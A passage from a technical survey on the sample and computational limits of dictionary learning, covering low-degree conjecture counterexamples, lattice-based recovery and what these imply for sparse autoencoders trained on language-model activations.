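where the second sum runs over all j ≠ l. With independent supports the covariances are zero. In the example, each atom is active half the time, so κ_j = 1/2 − 3/4 = −1/4, and each covariance is 1/6 − 1/4 = −1/12. The two sums combine into −¼(Σ (a_j·w)²)², which is −1/4 for every unit vector w in the space of the four atoms. In general, the second sum can add up to m(m−1)/2 unwanted terms to the tensor, so a decomposition into m rank-one terms need no longer exist.

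Weak dependence is less of a problem. Ma and colleagues proved a guarantee for coefficients scaled so that E[x_jᵏ] = 1, where k is even and E[x_j^(k/2) x_l^(k/2)] is at most τ for every pair of atoms. Moments in which some coefficient has an odd power must vanish. If all nonzero coefficients have the same magnitude, the second expectation is the probability that one atom is active when the other is. Higher moments suppress the unwanted terms when τ is small, and the algorithm runs in polynomial time if τ is below k^(−O(k)) and the desired accuracy and the overcompleteness are constant. In the example with a₁ and a₂, however, τ is 0.9. It is also large in a hierarchy, where one atom is active only when another is. If the dependent atom is active in half of the other's samples, and each atom's nonzero coefficients have a fixed magnitude, τ is at least √(1/2), or about 0.71.

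Two papers from 2026 study dependent supports in connection with sparse autoencoders. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) requires that each atom be the only one shared by some pair of observed supports. It also requires that, for every pair of atoms, two disjoint supports contain one atom each. Both conditions hold in the four-atom example, so they are not sufficient on their own. The theorem also assumes sufficiently diverse observations. A hierarchy, where one atom appears only with another, violates both conditions because every support that contains the first atom also contains the second.

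*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves recovery theorems for an ordinary and a hierarchical setting. Each sample has exactly s active atoms, with coefficients between 0 and 1. The distribution of the coefficients may change with the support, but for each support it must have a density bounded above and below, which rules out coefficients that all have the same magnitude. The four-atom ambiguity depends on equal magnitudes, since representing 2a₁ + a₂, for example, takes all four b's. The main step of the proof shows that if a learned dictionary accurately reconstructs all the data from one support, some set of learned atoms must span nearly the same space as that support. Both 2026 results start from a dictionary that already reconstructs the data well, and neither bounds the time needed to find one.

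## 2021 to 2026: algorithms that beat the predicted barriers

The lower bounds in the earlier sections cover only some kinds of polynomial-time algorithm, and an algorithm of another kind works for planted vectors with discrete entries. Diakonikolas and Kane (*Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, 2021) and Zadik, Song and colleagues (*Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering*, 2022) found it independently.

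In NGCA with a Bernoulli–Rademacher coefficient, each sample's component x along the hidden direction u is 0, +1 or −1 after rescaling. Low-degree polynomials need about ρ²d² samples, except at ρ = 1/3, where they need about d³. The new algorithm needs only d + 1. For d = 1,000 and ρ = 1/3, that is 1,001 samples instead of about a billion.

### An integer relation among the samples

The algorithm starts from the fact that d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are always linearly dependent. Take d = 2 and the three samples

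z₁ = (0.304, 1.022), z₂ = (1.736, −0.052), z₃ = (−1.28, −0.29).

Solving two linear equations gives the relation

0.57 z₁ + 1.22 z₂ + 1.79 z₃ = 0.

Now take the inner product of both sides with the unknown u. The inner product of z_i with u is the component x_i, so

0.57x₁ + 1.22x₂ + 1.79x₃ = 0.

This equation no longer contains u. If each x_i is 0, 1 or −1 and the x_i are not all zero, the only solutions are (1, 1, −1) and its negative, because 0.57 + 1.22 = 1.79. The equations u·z₁ = 1 and u·z₂ = 1 then give u = (0.6, 0.8).

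For large d there are too many patterns to try. The Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm avoids the search by looking for a short vector in a lattice. Let λ₁, …, λ_{d+1} be the coefficients of the linear relation and M an enormous number. Every list of integers t₁, …, t_{d+1} gives the lattice vector

(M · Σ λ_i t_i, t₁, …, t_{d+1}).

For the true components, the first entry is zero, so the vector's length is at most √(d+1). In the example with M = 1,000, the pattern (1, 1, −1) gives a vector of length 1.7, while (1, 1, 1) gives a first entry of 3,580. The integers (122, −57, 0) also satisfy the relation, but their vector has length 135.

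LLL runs in polynomial time and finds a nonzero lattice vector at most about 2^(d/2) times as long as the shortest one. Zadik and colleagues proved that this guarantee is enough here because, with high probability, every integer vector that is not a multiple of the true one has length above 2^(2d), so LLL must return the true components or a multiple of them. They also proved that d − 1 samples cannot determine u exactly, even for someone who knows all the components.

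The method extends to components that are integer multiples of a known spacing, with integers as large as 2^d. Diakonikolas and Kane allow any fixed set of known values. Neither result covers Bernoulli–Gaussian coefficients.

### How much noise the method survives

If each component differs slightly from its exact value, the error does little harm with three samples, because the best wrong pattern in the example gives 0.57 instead of 0. But in high dimensions there are so many integer vectors that some give values very close to 0 by chance.

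Diakonikolas and Kane estimate how much noise the method tolerates. Because LLL may return a vector far longer than the shortest, the analysis has to rule out accidental solutions whose integers are exponentially large in d. There are about 2^(d²) vectors of such integers, and by chance one of them will make Σ λ_i t_i as small as 2^(−d²). With d + 1 samples, the noise therefore has to be even smaller. With 2d samples, there are d independent relations, and an accidental solution would have to nearly satisfy all of them. The method then tolerates noise of about 2^(−d), up to a constant in the exponent.

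For d = 100, these limits are around 10⁻³⁰¹⁰ and 10⁻³⁰. Ordinary double-precision numbers have a relative rounding error of about 10⁻¹⁶, so storing the data in this format would make the method fail. The algorithm of Zadik and colleagues uses more than d⁴ binary digits after the point, or over 100 million per number at d = 100.

Only noise along u matters. The data contain plenty of Gaussian noise in the other directions, and the algorithm is unaffected by it.

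Theorists had seen something similar with linear equations modulo 2. In a problem Wein describes, each equation gives the sum modulo 2 of three of n unknown bits, and the task is to tell whether the right-hand sides are random or come from a true solution. Low-degree polynomials fail when there are far fewer than n^(3/2) equations, but Gaussian elimination needs only somewhat more than n. Defenders of the low-degree method reply that the lower bounds were meant for noisy problems, and that both Gaussian elimination and LLL are sensitive to noise. Gaussian elimination, for example, breaks down as soon as a small fraction of the equations are wrong.

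### Hardness from cryptography

Homogeneous continuous learning with errors (hCLWE), a close relative of the planted vector problem, gives this reply firmer support. In hCLWE, each sample's component along u takes equally spaced values, with probabilities that follow a Gaussian curve. Without noise, LLL recovers u from d + 1 samples. With Gaussian noise along u whose size is one over a polynomial in d, and a spacing of at most 1/(2√d), even detecting the hidden direction is hard. Zadik and colleagues cite a 2021 proof of this, which relies on an assumption already used in cryptography, that certain lattice problems are hard in the worst case even for quantum computers.

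This hardness holds for any polynomial number of samples and applies to all polynomial-time algorithms. It does not cover sparse coefficients, because the component is almost always nonzero. For d = 10,000, the spacing is at most 0.005 and the component is exactly zero in at most about 0.2% of samples. Sparse coefficients could not be hard in the same sense, because the spectral method works on them with about d² samples and tolerates moderate noise. The range between d and d² samples remains unclear for sparse coefficients. Zadik and colleagues left open whether a polynomial-time algorithm can work with order d samples when the components are ±1 plus noise well above the exponentially small level.

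They also point out a limitation of the defence. Planted clique is itself a noiseless problem, since resampling a small fraction of the edges would destroy the clique. The argument from noise therefore supports the hardness of finding a dense subgraph, but not of finding a true clique. A similar limitation applies to noiseless Bernoulli–Gaussian vectors, because noise would move the samples with x = 0 off their common hyperplane.

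### A precise conjecture and its conditions

Hopkins's 2018 thesis had tried to say exactly when low-degree lower bounds should imply hardness. Buhai, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False*, state the conjecture for data that consist of one bit for each pair of n items, such as the edges of a graph, or one bit for each set of k items. It has three conditions:

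- Under the null distribution, the bits are independent fair coin flips.
- Relabelling the items does not change the planted distribution.
- The algorithm must still succeed after noise has replaced each bit, with some fixed probability ε, by a fresh coin flip.

Under the low-degree conjecture, if the low-degree advantage stays bounded up to degree D, then no algorithm running in time n^(D/polylog n) can distinguish noisy planted data from null data. The polynomial-time version requires the advantage to stay bounded only up to degree (log n)^(1+c) for some c > 0.

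The noise condition excludes Gaussian elimination and LLL. The relabelling condition excludes counterexamples built from error-correcting codes, which Holmgren and Wein used in 2021 to refute a version of the low-degree conjecture without it. A random codeword of a suitable code looks like coin flips on every small set of positions, so low-degree polynomials cannot detect it, while a decoder can identify it even after noise has changed some bits. Decoding requires knowing which position is which, and a random relabelling hides this.

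As stated, the conjecture does not cover the planted sparse vector problem, where the data are real numbers in an N × d matrix whose rows and columns play different roles. Researchers have applied the conjecture to such problems by analogy.

### Codes that survive relabelling

Buhai and colleagues refuted the general version of the conjecture by hiding a polynomial in a graph. They pick a random polynomial p with about n^(1−6ε) coefficients over a finite field, a set of about n numbers in which one can add, multiply and divide. They take half of the vertices and, for each one, draw a random field element α, compute β = p(α), and encode both in binary as the vertex's edges to a small group of special vertices. They decide all other edges by coin flips, then randomly relabel the vertices to hide the special ones.

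A random polynomial takes independent values at any set of points smaller than its number of coefficients, just as one point on a random line gives no information about its slope. Any small set of edges therefore looks perfectly random, and the low-degree advantage is exactly zero up to degree n^(1−6ε).

The algorithm detects the polynomial by guessing the special vertices and their order, reading off the pairs (α, β), and using a decoding method for noisy polynomials to check whether more of the pairs lie on one curve than chance would explain. The noise leaves enough pairs intact because each has only about 2 log₂ n bits. With a million vertices, a pair has 40 bits, and if noise resamples 1% of the edges, about two thirds of the pairs are untouched.

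The guessing step takes time n^(O(log n)), which grows faster than any polynomial. With a million vertices there are about 10²⁴⁰ guesses. This running time is far below what the conjecture predicted for such a high degree, but it did not refute the polynomial-time version of the conjecture. The same idea gives a polynomial-time algorithm for rectangular arrays, where relabelling acts separately on each axis. Data matrices are also rectangular, so hardness predictions for them call for caution.

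In July 2026, Songtao Mao's *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* disproved the polynomial-time version by removing the need to guess. The construction uses arithmetic modulo 2. Each vertex has a hidden point, which is a string of about log n bits, and a longer vector whose entries are polynomials of degree r ≥ 3 in those bits. A random symmetric table combines the vectors of two vertices into a single bit, which determines whether an edge joins them. Mao proved that one can choose the points so that any set of up to about (log n)^(r−1) edges is exactly uniform.

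The test works in three steps:

1. Pick a multiple of log n vertices as anchors, and √n other vertices.
2. For each of the others, list its edges to the anchors as a column of bits, and extend the column with the products of up to s of these bits, where s is also of order log n.
3. Output "planted" if the extended columns are linearly dependent.

In a random graph, the √n columns are almost always linearly independent. In the planted graph, each edge to an anchor is a polynomial of degree at most r in the vertex's hidden point, so each product has degree at most rs. Such polynomials form a space of dimension below n^(1/4), so the √n columns must be dependent. If the noise rate is a small enough constant, more than n^(1/4) columns are unaffected by the noise, and these are still dependent.

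The test runs in time proportional to the input size, n², and works even when the relabelling and noise rate are unknown. Mao developed the construction with GPT-5.6 and used GPT-6 to reduce the running time. There is also a version with Gaussian data, so the failure is not limited to binary data.

These examples weaken the case that requiring noise tolerance rules out algebraic algorithms. Noise easily breaks Gaussian elimination on the original equations, but codes are algebraic structures designed to withstand noise. Defenders of the conjecture can still treat all algebraic structure as an exception. Mao suggests that a repaired conjecture should exclude structure that remains efficiently detectable after resampling, but nobody has found a natural condition that does so. A strong symmetry condition does help, though few problems of interest satisfy it. Hsieh and colleagues proved that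 if every reordering of the individual bits leaves the planted distribution unchanged, and low-degree tests cannot distinguish that distribution from coin flips, then no test at all works after noise is added.

### A counterexample without algebra

In robust subspace recovery, a fraction α of the samples lie in an unknown low-dimensional subspace and the rest are spread over all d dimensions. Jia and Vijayaraghavan (2026) showed in *Low-Degree Method Fails to Predict Robust Subspace Recovery* that low-degree polynomials fail on an easy case of this standard problem.

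The null distribution is y = λg, where g is a standard Gaussian vector and λ is an independent standard Gaussian number. The direction of y is uniform, and its length varies widely. In the simplest planted version, the subspace is the origin, so each sample is zero with probability α and otherwise comes from the null distribution. A program can detect the planted version by looking for samples that equal zero.

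With d = 1,000, α = 0.001 and N = 10,000, there are about ten zero vectors. A natural polynomial to try is the sum of the squared lengths of all samples. Each squared length averages 1,000, so the zeros lower the sum by about 10,000. But the samples vary so much in length that the sum has a standard deviation of about 142,000, so the change is only 0.07 standard deviations. If all samples were standard Gaussian vectors, whose lengths are nearly equal, the standard deviation would be about 4,500 and the same change would be about 2.2 standard deviations.

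Higher degrees do not help much. To detect the zeros, a polynomial would have to be far larger at the origin than elsewhere. But a degree-D polynomial with mean 0 and variance 1 under the null is at most of order √D at the origin, because null samples come arbitrarily close to the origin and a polynomial cannot rise abruptly there. Jia and Vijayaraghavan deduce that the advantage stays bounded as long as D is at most of order 1/(α²N). Ignoring constants, this limit is 100 in the example and a power of d in general.

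When the special samples lie along a line instead, the algorithm compares all pairs of samples, because two samples on the line are parallel while two random samples in high dimension are nearly perpendicular. The test still works if an adversary moves every sample by up to a sixteenth of its length, or if null samples replace a constant fraction of the data. The lower bound is weaker in this case because the moments match exactly only up to order about √(log d / log log d), which is below the degree of log d that people usually take as evidence of hardness.

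Buhai and colleagues had already found another example without codes. They compared random matrices that have no positive eigenvalue with matrices that have one tiny positive eigenvalue. Computing the largest eigenvalue distinguishes them, but polynomials of degree up to about n^(1/3) do not. Polynomials can approximate spectral methods with traces of matrix powers, but this works at degree log n only if the eigenvalue stands out from the rest by a constant factor. For a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix whose largest eigenvalue stands out by 0.1%, the formula in the low-degree section gives a power of about 7,000.

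| Counterexample | Polynomials fail up to degree | Running time of the algorithm | Noise it survives | Condition it does not meet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discrete planted vector | Any power of log N | Polynomial | Exponentially small | Constant noise |
| Buhai and colleagues, graph | n^(1−6ε) | n^(O(log n)) | Small constant rate | None |
| Buhai and colleagues, eigenvalue | About n^(1/3) | Polynomial | Mixing with a null matrix | Independent null entries |
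| Mao | About (log n)^(r−1) | n² | Small constant rate | None |
| Jia and Vijayaraghavan, zeros | About d^c | Nd | Small shifts, replaced samples | Independent null entries |

Robust subspace recovery is an exception to the claim that only algebraic or lattice structure beats the low-degree heuristic, because looking for zeros or parallel samples involves no finite fields or integer relations. Jia and Vijayaraghavan attribute the heuristic's failure to anti-concentration, the property that a well-spread distribution puts little probability on any small region. Their algorithm detects a small region that contains too many samples, which low-degree polynomials are too smooth to do.

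The argument from noise still partly applies to this example. Suppose noise mixes each sample with a fresh null sample in fixed proportions, as in the eigenvalue example. A zero vector then becomes a scaled-down null sample, with a random direction and a length that many ordinary samples share. For the values of α and N in the theorem, α²N tends to zero as d grows, and a direct calculation of the likelihood ratio shows that no test, however long it runs, can detect the planted samples after this mixing. The algorithm is robust to changes proportional to a sample's own length, which leave a zero vector unchanged, and to sufficiently small absolute shifts. Which kind of noise is appropriate is a matter of judgement, and Jia and Vijayaraghavan argue that no single choice is obvious when samples have such different lengths.

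### Could sparse data hide similar structure?

Despite the known failures, the low-degree method has a long record of success, which Wein catalogued. For many of those problems, researchers have also proved that low-degree polynomials succeed where the best known algorithms do. Researchers still use the method. Chen, Ding and colleagues used it in *Computation-Utility-Privacy Tradeoffs in Bayesian Estimation* (March 2026) to argue that privacy makes accurate estimation of a mean computationally harder. The useful question for dictionary learning is therefore whether its data contain any of the structures behind the known failures.

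Integer relations are the easiest to rule out, because continuous coefficients remove the integer structure, and so does any noise above an exponentially small level. If all coefficients are 0 or ±1 and there is no noise, however, each row of the code matrix X for a complete dictionary is a short integer vector in the row space of Y, so a lattice method might find it. The existing theorems do not cover this case, because they assume that all coefficients except one are Gaussian.

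Sparse data can contain small crowded regions. Samples that use the same s atoms lie in one s-dimensional subspace, so any s + 1 of them are linearly dependent. Searching N samples for such sets takes time about N^(s+1), which is practical only when s is very small. But for a dictionary with m close to d, the predicted barrier appears only when ρ = s/m is above about 1/√d, so s must be above about √d. For m = d = 10,000, that is 100 atoms per sample, and there are more than 10²⁴¹ possible supports. If atoms are active independently, two samples will practically never share a support. An algorithm can therefore use this structure only where other efficient methods should work anyway.

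With a complete dictionary and no noise, all samples that do not use a particular atom also lie in a larger subspace, a common hyperplane, but searching for dependent samples is as infeasible here as it is for a planted vector. Jia and Vijayaraghavan similarly distinguish recovering a subspace of small fixed dimension, which is easy, from recovering a hyperplane when the data are otherwise Gaussian, which researchers believe is hard.

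Hidden codes would require elaborate dependence among the coefficients, like that among the edges in the constructions by Buhai and colleagues and by Mao. Models with arbitrary supports allow such dependence, unlike models with independent coefficients, but nobody has suggested why natural data would follow polynomials over a finite field.

None of the known counterexamples carries over to noisy data with independent, continuously distributed sparse coefficients, so the barrier near d² samples remains a reasonable prediction there. But the next counterexample could use a structure that nobody has considered. Buhai and colleagues suggest that for old problems such as planted clique, decades of failed attempts may be as strong evidence as any lower bound, and they advise much more caution with new problems. Researchers have studied the planted sparse vector problem only since about 2013, and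 they believed a barrier of this kind was real for its Bernoulli–Rademacher version until LLL removed it in 2021.

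## 2022 to 2026: what the barriers mean for features in superposition

Elhage and colleagues formulated the superposition hypothesis in 2022 from experiments with toy networks. If the activations of trained language models also follow it, the barriers in the earlier sections can be expressed as numbers of tokens and latents. A latent is one hidden unit of a sparse autoencoder, and its decoder weights are one learned atom.

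### Tokens and latents compared with d²

A language model produces one activation vector per token in each layer, so N is the number of tokens. For d = 4,096, the fourth-moment barrier of about d² is 16.8 million samples. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained autoencoders on three language models, using up to 500 million tokens. One of the models, Qwen3-8B, has 4,096-dimensional layers, so the largest training set for its autoencoders was about 30 times d².

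The margin is wider in smaller models. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) used 406 million tokens for GPT-2 Small, and *Beyond SAEs* (Choi, Lim and colleagues, 2026) used 500 million for Pythia-160M. *DB-KSVD* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2026) used 2.6 million activations, which is fewer than d². It fitted atoms to them with a fast version of K-SVD, which alternates between coding the samples and updating the atoms.

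| Study and model | d | d² | Tokens | Tokens / d² | Most latents | Latents / d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Neill and colleagues, GPT-2 Small | 768 | 0.59 million | 406 million | 690 | 16,896 | 2.9% |
| Choi and colleagues, Pythia-160M | 768 | 0.59 million | 500 million | 850 | 12,288 | 2.1% |
| Ghosh and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 5.3 million | 500 million | 94 | about 65,000 | 1.2% |
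| Valentin and colleagues, Gemma-2-2B | 2,304 | 5.3 million | 2.6 million | 0.5 | 16,384 | 0.3% |

Sample size therefore does not limit recovery of typical features. The d² figure is conservative, because autoencoder codes are non-negative and so third moments also carry information. The corresponding threshold is about d^1.5, or 262,000. If s is below √d, which is 64 here, pairs of samples are enough to reveal shared atoms. With random atoms and coefficients of ±1, a shared atom contributes about 1 in magnitude to the inner product of two samples, while the remaining terms typically contribute s/√d, or 0.78 for s = 50.

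Rare features are a different matter. Along an atom that is active with probability ρ_j, the interference calculation from the section on moments gives a standardised excess kurtosis of 3ρ_j d²/s². Detecting an excess kurtosis κ below 1 takes roughly d²/κ² samples. For d = 4,096 and s = 50:

| Feature active in one token out of | Excess kurtosis along its atom | Samples a fourth-moment method needs |
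|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 2 | Fewer than 17 million |
| 100,000 | 0.2 | About 410 million |
| 1,000,000 | 0.02 | About 41 billion |

A feature that occurs once per million tokens occurs 500 times in 500 million tokens. If we knew which tokens these were, averaging their activations would give the atom's direction with an error of only about √(50/500), or 0.3. The data therefore contain enough information to estimate the direction, but a fourth-moment method cannot extract it. If a statistical-computational gap matters for language models, it probably matters for features like these. The estimate is rough, and methods that use higher moments or compare pairs of samples may do better when s is below √d.

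These translations rest on several assumptions:

- Supports are independent. Correlated features add unwanted terms to the fourth cumulant.
- Atoms are nearly random. Clusters of similar atoms make the equations ill-conditioned, so more samples are needed.
- The noise is Gaussian, or its moments are known. Otherwise it has a fourth cumulant of its own, which a method can mistake for features.
- Samples are independent. Choi and colleagues used texts of 1,024 tokens, and neighbouring tokens share a topic and a language, so 500 million tokens contain fewer than 500 million independent samples.

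The number of latents is also far below d² in every row of the first table. The largest dictionary that O'Neill and colleagues mention, which OpenAI trained on GPT-4, has 16 million latents. In a layer of 4,096 dimensions, that would be close to d² and well above the 5.6 million at which interference equals an atom's own signal.

A dictionary can have more or fewer latents than the network has features. In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate an effective number of features from how evenly the latents share the total activation. If p_i is the share of latent i, the estimate is exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), which equals the number of latents when all shares are equal. Any error in the dictionary carries over to the estimate, so the estimate cannot reveal features that the autoencoder missed.

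In theory, the true number of features can exceed d². Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner (2026), in *Effects of sparsity and superposition on loss in simple autoencoders*, studied a toy network whose output units raise their input to an odd power q. They proved that it can gain from storing about d^q features, or d³ for q = 3. It achieves the full gain only when about one feature or fewer is active at a time, which is much sparser than the codes autoencoders find in language models.

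### What a single encoder pass misses

Even with the right dictionary, the sparse codes still have to be found. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026) describes a sparse autoencoder as amortised sparse inference, in which one learned function replaces a separate optimisation for each sample. The amortisation gap is the difference between the codes this function produces and the best sparse codes for the same dictionary.

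O'Neill and colleagues proved that an encoder made of one linear map and a fixed nonlinearity always has a nonzero gap if two or more features can be active at once. Their theorem covers overcomplete dictionaries with the restricted isometry property, for which sparse optimisation could recover the codes exactly.

A ReLU encoder generally cannot recover x_j exactly when the dictionary is overcomplete. Suppose latent j outputs ReLU(w·y + b) and this always equals x_j. Whenever x_j is positive, w·y + b = x_j. Adding any amount of another atom a_l to y does not change x_j, so w·a_l = 0 for each of the m − 1 other atoms. These atoms normally span the whole space, so w = 0 and the latent's output is constant.

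The theorem does not give the size of the gap. If coefficients have size 1 and the encoder computes the inner product of y with each atom, interference from the other active atoms has a standard deviation of about √(s/d). For d = 4,096, s = 50 and 65,536 atoms, the standard deviation is 0.11, and a threshold of 0.5 gives about one false activation every five samples. For d = 768, s = 60 and only 3,072 atoms, it is 0.28, and the same threshold gives about 110 false activations per sample.

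Shi and colleagues report a similar contrast for worst-case guarantees. A single linear map that recovers every combination of s features requires d to be nearly quadratic in s, while sparse optimisation requires only about s times a logarithm. With s = 50 and m = 65,536, ignoring constants, the linear map needs 2,500 dimensions and sparse optimisation needs 360.

O'Neill and colleagues separated encoding from dictionary learning in experiments with m = 16, d = 8 and s = 3. They matched latents to features one to one, then scored the codes by their average correlation with the true codes.

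| What the method receives | Result |
|---|---|
| True codes to imitate | An encoder with a hidden layer of 1,024 units scored about 0.1 higher than the standard encoder |
| True dictionary | Encoders with a hidden layer scored nearly 10% higher; optimising each sample's code scored highest |
| Only the samples | Sparse coding scored over 10% higher on codes and about 10% higher on atoms than the autoencoder |

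The last comparison used only 1,024 training samples. In a larger test of the first kind, with m = 1,000, d = 200, s = 20 and 500,000 samples, the gap between the encoders was wider. Sparse coding also had its largest advantage at values of m, d and s for which compressed sensing theory predicts that recovery is possible.

The results on GPT-2 were less clear. O'Neill and colleagues trained three dictionaries of 16,896 atoms and had GPT-4o explain 500 features from each, then predict when each feature would be active. The median score was about 0.6 for the standard autoencoder and for sparse coding, and 0.83 for an encoder with a hidden layer. Sparse coding also had the largest reconstruction error. O'Neill and colleagues think they trained the sparse coding dictionary poorly, so we can't conclude from this test whether better inference finds better features in a language model.

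### Recovery when the true features are known

Choi and colleagues tested recovery on a larger synthetic problem. They drew random unit atoms in 768 dimensions, activated about 60 per sample, and gave each method a million samples. The next table covers the case where all atoms are equally frequent. "Atoms" is the average cosine similarity between true and learned atoms after one-to-one matching. "Codes" is the correlation with the true codes, first for the trained encoder and then after optimising each sample's code with the learned dictionary held fixed. TopK is an autoencoder that keeps only the k largest latents.

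| True atoms m | ReLU: atoms | ReLU: codes | TopK: atoms | TopK: codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.983 | 0.833 → 0.975 | 0.982 | 0.862 → 0.947 |
| 6,144 | 0.970 | 0.780 → 0.962 | 0.810 | 0.611 → 0.669 |
| 9,216 | 0.777 | 0.555 → 0.672 | 0.227 | 0.048 → 0.048 |
| 12,288 | 0.367 | 0.157 → 0.168 | 0.181 | 0.023 → 0.023 |

The dictionary in the top row is nearly right, and most of the error comes from the encoder. Better codes do not help in the bottom row, where the dictionary itself is wrong. The best of 12,288 random directions would have a cosine similarity of about 0.14 with a given atom, so the TopK score of 0.181 is barely above chance. The TopK autoencoder still explained 40% of the variance.

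Choi and colleagues then also replaced the encoder during training. Their method, ConSDL, codes each sample with an iterative Lasso solver, refits the selected coefficients without the ℓ1 penalty, and updates the dictionary. An extra penalty keeps atoms that are active together from becoming too similar. ConSDL recovered atoms and codes almost perfectly in all 16 settings, including those with m as large as 12,288 and those with very unequal frequencies.

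None of the known barriers rules this out. A million samples is more than d² (590,000), and the number of atoms is at most 2% of d². Decoding with the true dictionary would need about s log(m/s) = 320 dimensions, ignoring constants, which is fewer than half of those available. Since an efficient algorithm succeeds on these data, computational hardness cannot explain why the autoencoders fail on them.

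*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a harder test, with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions and about 20 active at a time. Three types of autoencoder explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. Here s log(m/s) is already about 100, equal to the number of dimensions, and m is about a third of d². Those limits cannot explain the other autoencoders' failure in one of the two data settings, however, because a TopK autoencoder recovered nearly all the features there.

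### What the training objective rewards

In *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) analysed an autoencoder that uses the same weights to encode and decode, has no bias, and is trained only to minimise reconstruction error. They state that the true feature directions minimise this error when the features are arranged in opposite pairs or regular polygons. Even with those directions, the encoder gets the feature values wrong. For example, if three features lie at 120° to one another in a plane and have the values 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the encoder outputs 0.3, 0 and 0.

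Part of this error is unavoidable because the three atoms sum to zero. The values 0.4, 0.2 and 0 therefore produce the same activation, and no decoder can distinguish the two codes. The rest of the error is an amortisation gap, because non-negative sparse coding would return 0.4, 0.2 and 0.

However, the claim about the minimum does not hold in general. An autoencoder with 2d latents, one for the positive half and one for the negative half of each coordinate axis, reconstructs every activation exactly whatever the true features are, because y_i = ReLU(y_i) − ReLU(−y_i). In the triangle example, the true directions leave some error, so they are not the minimum when there are four or more latents. Reconstruction alone therefore does not identify the features. Limiting the number of active latents to well below d excludes this solution, because it activates about one latent per dimension.

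Cui and colleagues also proved that exact recovery is optimal in the limit where at most one feature is active at a time, if no two feature directions have a positive inner product. At most 2d directions in d dimensions can meet that condition. Their simulations exceeded this maximum, with 200 features in 20 dimensions, but latents still mixed fewer features as the features became sparser.

The strength of the sparsity constraint matters too. In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) trained a toy network with 8 dimensions and 32 features, each active 5% of the time. The network represented 22 features and dropped the other 10. Bal then trained autoencoders with 128 latents and counted a feature as recovered if its absolute cosine similarity with some atom was at least 0.90.

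| Autoencoder | Active latents | Reconstruction error | Features recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, k = 4 | 4.0 | 0.0106 | 100% |
| TopK, k = 6 | 6.0 | 0.0017 | 53% |
| TopK, k = 13 | 12.9 | 0.0003 | 11% |
| ℓ1, strongest penalty | 4.4 | 0.0143 | 77% |
| ℓ1, weakest penalty | 14.7 | 0.0031 | 15% |

Fewer than two features were active on average, so 13 latents were far too many. They reconstructed the activations better but matched the features worse. The 11% figure is unstable, though. When Bal retrained the k = 13 autoencoder with deterministic arithmetic, 18 of the 22 features passed the same test. The ℓ1 autoencoders show the same trend, and their results don't depend on that run.

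A latent whose direction matches a feature may still fail to detect it. Bal presented each recovered feature on its own in 500 samples and checked whether the matched latent became active. In the retrained k = 4 autoencoder, two of the 22 latents never did, although their cosine similarities were above 0.999. Each latent's feature shared an axis with another feature that pointed the opposite way. The autoencoder learned one atom for the axis, and its ReLU passed only the positive side.

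Dictionary learning theory treats an atom and its negative as the same, which is harmless when coefficients can have either sign. When codes are non-negative, the two can be different features, and a recovery score that ignores sign counts both as found even if only one was learned. In an autoencoder for GPT-2 Small, Bal found matches for only 7 of 83 concepts, and one of the seven matched latents never activated for its concept.

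### Agreement between runs on real activations

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers compare methods or training runs. Valentin and colleagues evaluated K-SVD dictionaries on SAEBench, a set of tests that includes how well single latents identify given concepts. K-SVD did better than the standard ReLU autoencoder on most metrics and about as well as newer autoencoders, except in automatic interpretability. Valentin and colleagues suggest that such different methods may score alike because they are all near the theoretical limit.

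This is possible, but similar scores are weak evidence for it. Shi and colleagues cite autoencoders that scored close to fully trained ones on several such tests, even though their directions had barely moved from their random starting values. Valentin and colleagues also cite Jung and colleagues' lower bound on the total error, by which Valentin and colleagues' larger dictionary would need about m² samples, or 268 million. For a typical error of 0.3 per atom and equal signal and noise, the same bound requires only about 180,000.

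Training with different random seeds allows a more direct comparison. Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders trained on the same data with different seeds learn substantially different features. Both Choi et al. and Ghosh et al. started from this result. Choi et al. measured the agreement between runs in 36 configurations of language and vision models. Matched atoms from two ConSDL runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.84, compared with about 0.71 for six types of autoencoder. The correlation between codes was 0.78 for ConSDL and about 0.57 for the autoencoders.

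In their synthetic tests, agreement between seeds was strongly correlated with true recovery (0.90 for atoms and 0.99 for codes). Agreement doesn't prove recovery, though, because optimizing an objective with a single wrong optimum would also give the same answer every time.

Ghosh and colleagues varied the amount of data instead. For one type of autoencoder on Gemma-2-2B, they compared the features learned from smaller samples with those learned from 500 million tokens. With 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features matched closely, and with 50 million, 29% did. Reconstruction with 5 million tokens was already close to the level reached with 500 million.

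The increase between about 1 and 10 times d² could reflect a sample barrier, but it could also reflect rare features, because the estimate above implies that ten times as many samples reveal features about three times as rare. The reference run is also only one learned dictionary. Two runs on 500 million tokens might disagree about many features too, so it is unclear what maximum the 29% should be compared with.

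Ghosh and colleagues also proved that, under four conditions, an autoencoder trained on a fixed fraction of the data converges to the same features as one trained on all of it. Two of these conditions are unrelated to the amount of data: the objective must have only one optimal set of features, and training must approach the optimum.

### Four explanations of failure

A learned dictionary can be wrong because no efficient algorithm could find the true one, because a different dictionary scores better on the training objective, because training stopped at a local optimum, or because the activations do not follow the assumed generative model. Different experiments can distinguish these explanations.

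| Explanation | Training started from the true dictionary | Another efficient method on the same data |
|---|---|---|
| Computational hardness | Stays there, with a lower loss than random starts reach | Also fails |
| Wrong objective | Moves away while the loss falls | May succeed if its objective is different |
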